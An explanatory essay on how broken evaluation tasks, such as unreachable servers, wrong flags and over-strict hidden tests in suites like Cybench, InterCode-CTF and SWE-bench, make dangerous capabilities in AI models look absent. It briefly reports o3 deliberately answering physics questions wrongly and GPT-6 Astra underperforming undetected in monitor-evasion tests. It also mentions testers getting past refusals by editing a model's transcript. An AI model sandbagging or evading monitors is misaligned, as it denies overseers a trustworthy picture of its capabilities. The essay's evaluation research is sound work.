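# Broken tasks as a source of underestimated dangerous capabilities in AI models

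## How a failed task becomes evidence that a model is safe

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something, such as break into well-defended computer systems, that would let it or its user cause serious harm. AI developers and government institutes run these evaluations before a model's release. A common method is to give the model a task suite, a set of tasks that measures one kind of capability, and count how many it completes. A high count is a reason for stronger safeguards, while a low count serves as evidence that the model cannot do the harmful thing and that its developer can release it without those safeguards.

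Some tasks do not work as intended. The instructions may omit necessary information, a server may fail to start, or the grading program may reject a correct answer. A capable model then fails just as an incapable one would. A task is broken if a defect in one of its parts prevents its result from showing whether the model has the capability. To what extent can broken tasks make a dangerous capability look absent, and how does that affect judgments based on the score?

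### From a harm to a score

Testers cannot have a model attack a real power grid to see whether it succeeds, so they choose smaller tasks that seem to need the same skills and that a program can score. In cybersecurity, these are often capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver exploits a planted weakness to find a secret string, the flag. For research automation, *MLAgentBench* (2023) gives the model a training script and some data, with the goal of improving accuracy, and typically scores the predictions the model submits. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), an early suite for autonomy, addressed the worry that a model might copy itself, gather resources and keep running without human help. Its tasks ranged from searching a filesystem for a password to carrying out a targeted phishing attack.

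The model attempts the tasks, and each task's checker marks the attempt as pass or fail. Testers compare the resulting score with a capability threshold, the level of dangerous capability at which a developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. OpenAI commits to not deploying such a model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and at Critical it also requires safeguards during development.

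People have to judge what the number of solved puzzles implies about "reasonably hardened targets", because there is no formula for it. At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, the group determined that neither model reached High in any of the three areas. Such a finding can weigh heavily in the decision to deploy a model. In the framework, OpenAI wrote that "our models' own limitations have given us confidence" that earlier models were safe to deploy. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) calls this reasoning an inability argument: the model is acceptably safe because it could not do serious harm even if it tried.

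A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability only while the model still fails the tests, so the soundness of the tests matters most for models that fail them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) presents Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, so for cyber risk OpenAI has to rely on safeguards and the model's behaviour instead.

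Each step of the inference can go wrong separately. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the steps from score to capability, from capability to real-world usefulness, and from capability to safe deployment. Broken tasks cause errors in the first step, before anyone has asked whether the puzzles resemble a real attack.

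### The parts of a task

Dynastic is among the simplest capture-the-flag tasks. It comes from *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a suite of 40 professional-level challenges taken from four competitions. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) uses it as its introductory example. The solver receives a short piece of code that encrypts a message, along with an encrypted message that contains the flag.

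The code moves each letter forward in the alphabet by its position in the message, counting from zero and wrapping round after Z. CAT becomes CBV because C stays put, A moves one place, and T moves two. Other characters stay unchanged but still count as positions, so a solver who counts only the letters gets the wrong answer. To solve the task, a model has to read the code, work out the rule, write a few lines of code that shift every letter back, run them, and submit the result.

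Even here, many parts have to work. The instructions state the goal and point to the files. The environment is the computer the model works on. In Cybench, this is a container, a sealed-off Linux system that holds those files. The tools are what the model uses to act in the environment, in this case shell commands. The scaffold is software that passes the model's commands to the environment and returns the output, repeating this until the model submits an answer or runs out of steps. The checker compares the submitted string with the stored flag and awards 1 for a match or 0 otherwise. The harness runs the whole process by starting the environment, connecting the model to it, and recording and grading the run.

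A task also has a reference solution, which the model doesn't see. The task author writes it and runs it to check that the task can be passed at all. Zhang and colleagues wrote a solution script for every Cybench task because many challenges in circulation can't be built or solved, and an automatic process reruns these scripts. Reference solutions can be faulty too. Honarvar and colleagues had to drop some challenges from Intercode, another suite, partly because one supplied solution contained a bug and other challenges had no solution that a program could run.

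The right-hand column below gives invented defects, not faults of the real Dynastic.

| Part | In Dynastic | A defect that would mislead testers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Recover the flag from these files | They omit the format in which the checker expects the flag |
| Environment | Container with the cipher code and the encrypted message | The message comes from a different version of the code |
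| Tools | Shell commands | The shell cannot run any programming language |
| Reference solution | Script that shifts each letter back | The script prints a stored flag, so it "works" even if the files are wrong |
| Checker | Comparison with the stored flag | The stored flag contains a typing error |

A typing error in the stored flag makes the task unsolvable as shipped, because even correct work can't pass. An omitted format is less serious, since a model may guess the right one, but the result still depends on something other than skill at codebreaking. Either defect can cause a false failure, which is a run scored as a failure because of a task defect although the model could do, or did, the work. A task is sound if correct work passes and incorrect work fails.

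Harder tasks have more places for defects. In MOTP, another Cybench task, the solver must find a leaked password in a website's files, exploit a bug in how the site checks one-time codes, and then run the attack against a live copy of the site. The real flag is only on the live server, and the files contain a dummy. If that server were down, or if its address differed from the one in the instructions, a model could plan the entire attack correctly and still score zero.

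### Why success and failure carry different weight

A model that submits the flag has shown that it can break the cipher, but submitting nothing is much weaker evidence that it can't. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, bases its account of evaluations on this asymmetry. It argues that a completed task conclusively establishes a capability, and so gives a lower bound on what the model can do, but that failures give no upper bound, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out all of the model's capabilities.

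The main example comes from cybersecurity. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, flaws in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Another team, Project Naptime, put the same model in a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when given several. Treating the original 5% as the model's limit would have greatly underestimated its ability.

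A success is conclusive only if the model did the intended work. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) lists other ways a model can get the right string: it may read a flag that someone left exposed, remember a published solution, look one up, or guess. Such a success is a false pass, and it does not establish a lower bound on the skill the task was meant to test.

A failed task supports the conclusion that a model lacks a dangerous capability only if three conditions hold. The task must be sound. The testers must have brought out the model's full ability through prompts, tools, attempts and computing budget, a process called elicitation. The tasks must also represent the harm, since a model might fail every puzzle in a suite and still manage an attack that resembles none of them.

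Failing a task is weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability when the task might be broken. Suppose that a capable model passes a working task nine times in ten and an incapable model never does. One failure is then ten times as probable from the incapable model as from the capable one, which is fairly good evidence of inability. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the task is unsolvable, the capable model fails with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, and the ratio drops from 10 to about 5.

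More attempts do not fix this. Three independent failures on a task known to be sound would raise the ratio in favour of inability to 1,000. But if the task has a one-in-ten chance of being defective, the ratio can never exceed 10, however many times the model tries, because a defect would make every attempt fail. These numbers are only illustrative, but in general, if the chance that the task is unsolvable is *b*, repeated failure can never raise the ratio above 1/*b*.

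Barnett and Thiergart qualify their conclusion that evaluations "cannot establish upper bounds." They write that a failure does not "on its own" give strong evidence of absence, which leaves room for failures backed by other support. They also grant that for misuse by people, as opposed to a model acting on its own, testers need only be better than the attackers at drawing out the model's abilities. In principle, a failure in the hands of very good testers could then be strong evidence that the model lacks the ability. But this is true only if the task is sound. If the checker holds the wrong string, even testers with better prompts and tools than any attacker will record a failure, while an attacker who goes after a real system doesn't have to satisfy that checker.

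### Other causes of a low score

Broken tasks are one of several reasons why a capable model may score badly, and the others call for different remedies. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, discusses several of these reasons. It covers 6,390 runs by agents built on nine models, on 71 capture-the-flag tasks. One agent refused to comply in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's detector for policy violations in 30%. Those failures came from safety training and filters, so they reveal little about skill, and someone who found a way round the refusals might get a quite different result. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, the testers often dealt with refusals by editing the model's record of its own earlier output, without adding any information about the task.

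A model can also fail a task because its token budget is too small. Honarvar and colleagues allowed each run 200,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. They chose challenges that models could already solve within that limit, which suited their purpose, and they describe the rest only as almost never solved within it. A test of whether a model is dangerous also needs to account for what the model could do with more tokens. Kirgis and colleagues cite an analysis of cyber evaluations in which performance kept rising up to 50 million tokens, 250 times the limit Honarvar and colleagues used, with roughly equal gains each time the budget grew by the same factor.

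A model may also fail on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Kirgis and colleagues report that in one case, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalized for performing too well on physics questions and should therefore answer incorrectly. In adversarial tests that pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, OpenAI found that the model could strategically underperform without being detected. This finding does not show that the model underperformed in its ordinary evaluations.

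The fault in a broken task lies in the test and remains whichever model takes it. Better prompts, a larger budget or a more willing model can turn a refusal or a weak attempt into a pass, but none of them corrects a wrong answer key. The literature does not always distinguish broken tasks from refusals and weak attempts. Kirgis and colleagues describe agents on τ-Bench Airline, a customer-service benchmark, as "under-elicited", although they traced the problem to errors and ambiguities in half of its 50 tasks.

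It is impossible to tell from the score alone why a model failed, and sometimes the model's own messages don't make it clear either. In the AI Security Institute's study, several agents often gave up on difficult tasks, and in about 30% of their messages they said, in effect, that the task couldn't be solved with the information given. Such a claim shows a lack of persistence if the task is sound but is correct if the task is unsolvable, and the checker gives it zero in both cases.

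### Cases that could count either way

A missing tool is the standard borderline case between a broken task and weak elicitation. According to Kirgis and colleagues, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit lab that builds tools for inspecting AI systems, raised performance on a cyber evaluation by 10% just by installing Python packages that the benchmark's default scaffold lacked. One could call the original set-up broken, because the tasks needed those packages, or equally call it weak elicitation, because a more careful tester would have supplied them or a more resourceful model might have managed without them.

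A reasonable way to tell whether the task is broken is to run the reference solution in the same environment the model had, with the same tools and limits. If it fails because a package is missing, correct work that follows the author's approach could not pass either, and the task is broken as run. If it succeeds, the model's failure is more likely due to the model or its elicitation. However, the instructions or the checker could still be faulty, because the task's author knows what the instructions left out and writes the answer in the form the checker accepts.

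Budgets raise a similar difficulty. For Kirgis and colleagues, whether a tight budget undermines a score depends on what the benchmark is claimed to measure. If it is claimed to measure a general capacity for cyberattacks, a token limit that stops the agent too early makes the score a poor measure of that capacity. If it is claimed to measure only one model with one scaffold and one budget, the score is accurate, and the error lies in reading more into it. Dangerous-capability evaluations usually have to support the broader claim. Even so, it seems better to treat a tight budget as weak elicitation unless the reference solution could not finish within it, since otherwise almost any failure would count as a broken task.

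Other obstacles may be part of the capability being tested. The agents in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* often failed to create accounts with email providers and similar services. For most tasks, the testers supplied working credentials so that they could examine the remaining steps, but a few tasks in the pilot suite tested account creation itself. Both choices are defensible because a model surviving on its own would have to create accounts, whereas a human accomplice could supply them. Testers therefore have to decide which harm the score is meant to rule out before they can tell whether a blocked sign-up page is a defect or a fair part of the test.

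## Cyber challenges that cannot be solved as shipped

Most tasks in the public cyber suites began as challenges in human hacking competitions, where they usually worked. Many of their defects appeared later, when someone copied the challenges into a test harness.

### How a working challenge breaks

During a competition, the organisers run the vulnerable program on their own server. Contestants get a description, an address to connect to and sometimes files, and they submit flags to a platform that stores the right answers. The organisers rarely maintain the server for long afterwards. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Cyber-Zero* while training hacking agents. They needed 340 challenges from three public suites to test the agents, and 17 would not run even after repairs.

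To keep a challenge usable, the builder of a suite has to recreate what the organisers hosted, usually by running the vulnerable program in a container on the tester's own machine. This requires a Dockerfile, which specifies how to build the container, and a network alias, which gives the container an additional name on the network. The original instructions still give the address of the competition's server, so the harness has to use the alias to direct that address to the local copy.

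InterCode-CTF, the suite called Intercode above, has 100 challenges from picoCTF, a practice site for high-school students. Some require the solver to connect to picoCTF's own servers, and Zhuo and colleagues dropped seven because those servers no longer ran. A model could work out the whole attack from the supplied files and still have no server to run it against. NYU CTF Bench, which comes from a university-level competition called CSAW, had faults in its local setup. One challenge lacked its alias and port number, and another lacked its container configuration. Zhuo and colleagues fixed both, but they had too little information to rebuild the configuration of seven others, and an eighth lacked files it needed to start.

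One fault was in a copy of Cybench that another research team had redistributed. The alias for a challenge called ezmaze began with "crypto" instead of "crypt", so a model that used the correct address could not have reached the service. The Cybench team confirmed that the original suite did not contain this error. Two testers could therefore both report a score on Cybench when only one had a fully working copy.

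A challenge can also start up correctly and still be unsolvable. The flag for Task 59 of InterCode-CTF depended on a website's metadata, and the website has since changed, so correct work now produces a string that the checker rejects. In the log, this looks like an ordinary wrong answer. Two other InterCode-CTF tasks require the solver to look at an image, which makes them unsolvable in a text-only harness. A model that accepts images might solve them if the harness passed it the image.

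Missing tools are harder to classify. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) traced many failures on InterCode-CTF to missing Python libraries combined with the agents' inability to fix errors when trying to install them.

Some of these defects are easy to detect automatically. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) describes a pipeline that turns 658 old challenges into containers. A script checks that each container builds and runs, and that its service responds on the expected port. This catches a dead service or a wrong port number, but it would not catch an outdated flag or a missing file that only the solver needs, because the container still starts and the service still responds.

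### InterCode-CTF and its early scores

InterCode-CTF is the best-documented case of a cyber suite making models look much weaker than they were, and broken tasks were only a small part of the reason. The models involved are now old, but the numbers allow a rough estimate of how much broken tasks contributed.

Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) at Palisade Research, a nonprofit, re-examined the suite in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* and excluded 15 of the 100 tasks. Twelve needed unavailable internet resources, two needed vision, and one, Task 59, had an outdated flag. They kept Task 15 after correcting its flag format. They report that Google DeepMind had excluded the same 15 tasks and seven more in an earlier evaluation of dangerous capabilities. That would leave 78 tasks, but they give DeepMind's total as 81.

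The suite's creators reported in 2023 that GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 tasks. After the 15 exclusions, that is at most 40 of 85, or 47%. The share may be lower because some of the missing servers may still have been running in 2023, and GPT-4 may have solved a few of the excluded tasks. Palisade's best agent solved 81 of the 85.

| Model and set-up | Tasks solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original result | 40 of 100 | 40% |
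| GPT-4, original result without the 15 exclusions | at most 40 of 85 | 47% |
| GPT-4o, basic agent, one attempt | 26 of 85 | 31% |
| GPT-4o, basic agent, ten attempts | 43 of 85 | 51% |
| GPT-4o, improved agent, five attempts | 79 of 85 | 93% |
| GPT-4o with plans by o1-preview, improved agent, five attempts | 81 of 85 | 95% |

The score rose by 55 percentage points, from 40% to 95%. If the broken tasks are removed first, their removal accounts for about 7 of these points and everything else accounts for the other 48. Improving the agent first raises the score from 40% to 81%, and removing the broken tasks then adds another 14 points. The share attributed to defects depends on the order of the calculation because an unsolvable task makes no difference to an agent that would have failed it anyway. In either order, defects explain at most about a quarter of the increase.

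Part of the remainder comes from newer models, since the original result used GPT-4 and the final agent used GPT-4o and o1-preview. But better elicitation was enough to triple GPT-4o's own score on the same 85 tasks, from 26 to 79. The basic agent had ten turns and saw only its last five commands, with at most 500 characters of each command's output. The improved agent had 30 turns and more tools, wrote a short thought before each command, and made a plan partway through.

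Turtayev and colleagues then removed the improvements one at a time. The agent solved 81 tasks with all of them, 78 without the extra software packages, and 77 with ten turns. Among changes to the set-up rather than the model, restoring InterCode's original command parser lowered the total most, to 73. That parser is arguably a fault in the harness, because it could reject a sensible command over its format, but the best agent solved only eight fewer tasks with it.

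DeepMind's result supports the same conclusion. Its Gemini 1.0 model solved 24 of 81 tasks, which Turtayev and colleagues cite among earlier results that suggested weak hacking ability. DeepMind had already removed the broken tasks that Palisade later identified, so they can't have caused the low score. DeepMind may also have removed some tasks that could be solved. Palisade kept seven other tasks that DeepMind dropped, and its agent failed only four tasks in the whole suite, so it must have found the flags for at least three of the seven.

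Excluding tasks can also distort comparisons between agents. Palisade compared its agent's 95% with 72% for an earlier agent, EnIGMA, which had been scored on all 100 tasks. If EnIGMA solved none of the 15 tasks Palisade excluded, its score on the remaining 85 would be 85%, and the lead would be about 10 points rather than 23.

However, the defects mattered a great deal in one category, binary exploitation, which means taking control of a running program through a flaw in its code. InterCode-CTF had four such tasks, and GPT-4 solved none of them. Palisade excluded three of the four, and its agent solved the other. Anyone who took GPT-4's 0% as evidence that models could not exploit programs would have been relying on a single usable task.

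Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade also worried that the models had seen the answers in training. When stuck, an agent built on GPT-3.5 sometimes submitted flags that belonged to other tasks, so the researchers asked an agent to submit flags without solving anything. It got nine right. In another case, an agent working on Task 16 used a web address from Task 54 and returned the flag for Task 54. The researchers concluded that the training data probably included part of the suite, though they could not confirm it.

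This makes the 95% doubtful as a measure of hacking skill. If the final agent solved all nine tasks with guessable flags, leaving them out still gives 95% (72 of 76). But a test of bare recall would miss a model that partly remembers a published solution and works out the rest. Memory is a less convincing explanation for the jump from 26 to 79 tasks solved, because GPT-4o had the same memory under both set-ups. A better agent might have helped it use more of what it remembered, but that seems unlikely to explain most of the 53 extra tasks.

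### Two inspections of NYU CTF Bench

More recent work has found similar defects in NYU CTF Bench. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) built a system for testing agents in live competitions and used the older benchmark for comparison. They counted 210 challenges in the older benchmark and flagged 26 as needing attention.

| Problem | Challenges | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| No Docker files | 9 | 6 |
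| Links to the organisers' internal network or to dead addresses | 7 | 4 or 5 |
| Essential files missing | 5 | 0 |
| Oddities that the author seems to have intended | 5 | left as they were |

For the second row, their text gives a total of five repairs but names only four. The last row contains challenges with fake flags, hidden files or strange error messages. These can look like defects to a tester, but a decoy flag may be part of the puzzle, and "repairing" it would make the task easier than its author intended.

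Zhuo and colleagues had gone through the same suite a year earlier and listed ten problem challenges, only five of which are also on Lee and colleagues' list. Zhuo and colleagues gave up on three of these five, but Lee and colleagues later got them running, so "cannot be fixed" partly reflects how much effort the tester can spare. Zhuo and colleagues reported that the fourth, a reverse-engineering task about ransomware, was missing a configuration file, while Lee and colleagues considered its oddity intentional. Neither team could get the fifth running.

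The teams may have had different copies of the suite, and they seem to have applied different tests. Zhuo and colleagues mainly report tasks that they could not set up. The five challenges that Lee and colleagues found were missing essential files are not on the earlier list, so they may have started normally and been scored as ordinary failures. The small overlap suggests that neither team found every broken task.

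Lee and colleagues' table marks as lost 11 tasks that nobody could repair. Five were binary exploitation and four were attacks on websites, although these two categories make up only about a quarter of the suite in Zhuo and colleagues' count. They are probably overrepresented because such challenges need a live target, whereas a cryptography puzzle may need only a file or two. InterCode-CTF lost three of its four binary exploitation tasks in much the same way. Attacking a running system is also closer to the harm that dangerous-capability evaluations are about, so this kind of breakage tends to remove or spoil the most relevant tasks.

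A run can hang because of the agent's own mistake as well as a faulty environment. Lee and colleagues logged 3,024 attempts by three older models and two agents on NYU CTF Bench, and 870 of them stalled until the system suspended them. Lee and colleagues attribute these failures to the execution environment rather than to the agent's reasoning. Typically, though, the agent had opened a text editor that never returned control or written a script with an endless loop. A person would have pressed a key to interrupt the program. If the harness gave the agent no way to do that, the tools contributed to the failure, but the agent still made the mistake, so counting all 870 as environment failures seems too generous. Some agents also waited for output that a vulnerable program never printed, and the log of such a run looks the same whether the agent misunderstood the program or the program was broken.

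Targets can also be unreachable in evaluations of current models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes some runs where this happened but does not give the cause.

### What testers leave out of Cybench

Testers often run only some of Cybench's 40 tasks, for reasons that may be unrelated to defects. Inspect Evals, an open-source collection of ready-to-run evaluations, includes 39 of them. In March 2026 its maintainers removed MOTP, the one-time-code challenge described earlier, over a concern about its software licence. They did not report that it was unsolvable. For the remaining tasks, they recommend running the reference solutions first, although some challenges in the Inspect Evals version don't have one.

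Anthropic also ran 39 of the 40 tasks for its 2025 system card on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and each model solved 22. It attributed the omission to "infrastructural and timing constraints". That could mean anything from a server that would not start to a shortage of staff time, so it is unclear whether the missing task was broken. In the same system card, Anthropic calls its challenges in exploiting programs "effective rule-out evaluations", reasoning that a model without this skill is unlikely to carry out cyber operations alone or give experts meaningful help. If a model failed one of these challenges because the challenge was broken, the failure would wrongly count as direct evidence of low risk.

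A few months later, Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* used 35 Cybench tasks and gave no reason for the number. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 18 of them and Claude Opus 4 solved 16, where solving meant passing at least once in 30 attempts. Dropping four tasks could lower Opus 4's count by at most four, but it fell from 22 to 16. Something else must also have changed between the two reports, such as the set-up or the rule for counting a task as solved.

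Omitting a task keeps it from producing a false failure but reduces the suite's coverage. If the omitted tasks are the ones with complicated servers, the suite can become less like a real attack even though every remaining task is sound.

Later models have more or less shown that the remaining tasks can be solved. According to a third-party summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company runs a 35-task subset of the suite by Zhang and colleagues because of infrastructure constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 solved every task on each of 30 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview did the same over 10 attempts. If these are the same 35 tasks as before, in the same versions, the 19 that Opus 4 failed were solvable, and its failures came from the model or the way Anthropic ran it. This assumes that the later models solved the tasks as intended, which is less certain for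 public challenges whose answers are online.

### Completion as proof

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has also built longer tests called cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack in many stages. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from scouting a company's network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. No model finished it until the spring of 2026, so before then an outsider who saw only the scores could not rule out that one of the steps was impossible.

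AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished. A single honest completion shows that the range can be solved from start to finish, so Opus 4.6 must have failed for some reason other than an impossible step, such as lack of skill or too small a budget. AISI gave the models up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit.

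This reasoning applies only to the version of the range that was completed. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published shortly afterwards, mentions plans to enhance the existing ranges and add active defences, and a changed range would need a new completion to show that it still works. A completion also does not show that the environment worked in every run. If a server had occasionally failed to start, some of Mythos Preview's seven incomplete attempts could be false failures.

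When nobody has completed a task, a model's failure on it may reflect a limit of the model or a fault in the task. In the first round of tests, Mythos Preview did not complete AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the range. A newer version of the model later completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10. Unless AISI changed "Cooling Tower" between the two rounds, the range was already solvable when the earlier attempts failed.

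A larger token budget can also show that an unsolved task is solvable. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. At the lower limit, those tasks would have had no successes, just like unsolvable ones, and deleting them as broken would have removed sound, hard tasks.

Some suites have no known completed run. *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, from Irregular, a company that tests models for Anthropic and OpenAI, introduced a set of realistic attack scenarios that no model had solved at the time. Irregular argues that its evaluations can be trusted because experts build them. Expert design makes an impossible step less likely, but specialists also produced the Cybench copy with one wrong letter in an alias. A completed run by a person or a script would be better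 evidence that the scenarios can be solved.

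## Checkers that reject correct work in software-engineering tests

A completed run proves that a task can be solved, but not that the checker will accept other correct solutions. This limitation matters most in software engineering, where there are usually many correct ways to make the same change.

### How hidden tests grade a code change

SWE-bench is the best-known suite of this kind. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and users report bugs in posts called issues. A programmer who fixes an issue submits a pull request, which contains the changed code and often some unit tests, short programs that run a piece of code and check the result. Each SWE-bench task uses an issue that someone had already fixed this way. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and it has to change the code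 to fix the problem.

The checker then runs two groups of the project's own tests, which the model never sees. The first group fails on the old code and passes with the original fix, so it checks whether the model has resolved the issue. The second group passes both before and after the fix, so it checks that the model hasn't broken anything else. The model's change must pass every test in both groups.

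OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes three defects that can make SWE-bench's grading reject correct work. The tests may be stricter than the request, for instance by accepting only one programmer's way of fixing the issue. The request may omit something that the tests require. The environment may be set up so that tests fail whatever the model submits.

Task 14520, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, has a strict test and an incomplete request. A user noticed that the "copy" option in a text-processing function did nothing, because the code always used a fixed value instead. The user pointed to the relevant lines and asked whether they had missed something. One reasonable response would be to make the option work.

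The project's developers chose to phase the option out instead. The hidden test uses the option and checks for a warning that "'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22", followed by a sentence giving the version in which support will end. The issue doesn't mention a warning. To pass, a model would have to guess that the developers wanted to retire the option, then write the same message, including the version numbers, that they had settled on in a discussion the model can't see. A model that made the option work would have fixed the reported bug, but the checker would record a false failure.

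Running the reference solution would not reveal this defect. In SWE-bench, the reference solution is the developers' fix, which comes from the same pull request as the test and prints the message the test expects.

### The 2024 repair

OpenAI examined SWE-bench because it was using the suite as safety evidence. The company's Preparedness Framework then had a risk category called Model Autonomy, and the ability to complete software-engineering tasks unaided was a key part of its Medium level. SWE-bench was one of several evaluations OpenAI used to track this level, so a score that was too low could contribute to OpenAI rating a Medium model below Medium. OpenAI concluded that the suite was "systematically underestimating models' autonomous software engineering capabilities".

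To repair it, OpenAI hired 93 developers experienced in Python to screen a random sample of 1,699 tasks. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the issue was too vague and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI kept the most severe of the three ratings and dropped any task rated 2 or 3 on either question, along with tasks that had other major problems. This removed 68.3% of the sample.

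By this rule, 38.3% of the tasks had an issue that was too vague, and 61.1% had unfair tests. These shares add up to 99.4%, well above the overall 68.3%, so at least 31% of the tasks must have had both problems. This overlap is expected because both problems often come from a single mismatch between the issue and the test. In the scikit-learn task, either loosening the test or adding the warning to the issue would remove the mismatch.

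OpenAI and the SWE-bench team selected 500 of the remaining tasks to form SWE-bench Verified. With the best open-source scaffold, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original.

The new set contained fewer long tasks, but the difference is too small to explain the result. The developers estimated that 22% of the original tasks would take an experienced engineer more than an hour, compared with 9% of the new set. If GPT-4o could solve none of these longer tasks, its original score of 16% would mean that it solved about 21% of the shorter ones. At that rate, it would have scored only about 19% on the new set.

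OpenAI also compared scores on tasks of similar estimated difficulty. If the repair had only shifted the mix toward easier tasks, scores within each difficulty band would not have risen. Averaged over all the scaffolds, they did rise, most clearly in the two easiest bands, which contained the most tasks. SWE-bench Lite, an earlier subset designed to be easier, showed no such rise.

This comparison answers the simple form of the objection, but the surviving tasks may still have been easier than the removed ones in the same band. The time estimates were for versions of the tasks without defects, so they left out the work of interpreting a vague issue, which is part of a programmer's job. Some of the removed tasks may therefore have been difficult but fair.

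The filter was also deliberately overcautious, since a single developer's objection removed a task. If each developer wrongly objected to one sound task in ten, independently of the others, the filter would discard 27% of all sound tasks. OpenAI acknowledged that the filter probably removed too many tasks, but accepted this to be more confident in those that remained.

GPT-4o's two scores show that many of the discarded tasks were possible to pass. Of every 1,000 original tasks, about 317 survived the filter, and at 33.2% GPT-4o would solve 105 of those. Its 16% score on the original set means 160 solved tasks in every 1,000, so the other 55 must have come from the 683 that the filter removed, or about 8% of them. This estimate assumes that the 500 tasks are typical of all the survivors, and some of the passes may have come from remembered fixes or lenient tests. Even so, the share of tasks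 that a model could never pass is clearly lower than 68.3%.

As in the hacking suites, elicitation could affect scores even more than broken tasks do. Removing flawed tasks roughly doubled GPT-4o's score, while GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold.

### Tests that fail whatever the model submits

The repair also included a new harness that ran each task in a Docker container. The original release had used conda, a tool that installs software packages without isolating the task from the rest of the machine. John Yang, one of the creators of SWE-bench, called this choice "a nightmare for reproducibility" in *Benchtalks #2* (2026), an interview published by the data company Snorkel AI. He recalled that the suite's 2,294 tasks had not been hard to find but had taken three or four months to make reproducible.

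Containers did not solve the problem completely. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that it runs only 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The other 16 don't run reliably on its systems, typically because the tests need network access or the project version conflicts with the packages specified for it. OpenAI similarly tested GPT-5 on 477 tasks, and Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489, although it later repaired the missing tasks and used all 500.

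These defects often come from one tester's set-up rather than from the task itself. Models had already solved 11 of Epoch's 16 excluded tasks in runs on a separate SWE-bench leaderboard. Excluding the 16 tasks also has little effect on scores. It would change GPT-5 Mini's result on that leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%, and could shift a score by at most 3.2 points.

A careful prompt can also prevent some false failures. Epoch AI tells the model not to modify the project's tests. Without this instruction, a model might reasonably rename a function throughout the project and update the tests to match. The checker would then record a failure because it runs the original tests, which use the old name.

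### Defects that survived the repair

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported.

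The engineers found that 59.4% of these tasks had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Defect | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that accept only particular implementation details | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests for functions that the issue does not request | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

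A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, illustrates the most common defect. The task is to make a diagram-drawing feature show the types that programmers have written into their code. The original developer did this with a new function called get_annotation, and the hidden tests import that function by name. A model that makes the same change but gives its function another name gets an import error before the tests can check its work.

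One task from sympy, a mathematics library, is based on a pull request that fixed three separate issues with one function. The task describes only one of these issues, but the tests check all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% defect rate applies only to the 138 tasks, which OpenAI chose because a strong model often failed them, and not to the whole suite. Models are much more likely to fail broken tasks often than sound ones, so these tasks probably contained more than their share of the suite's defects.

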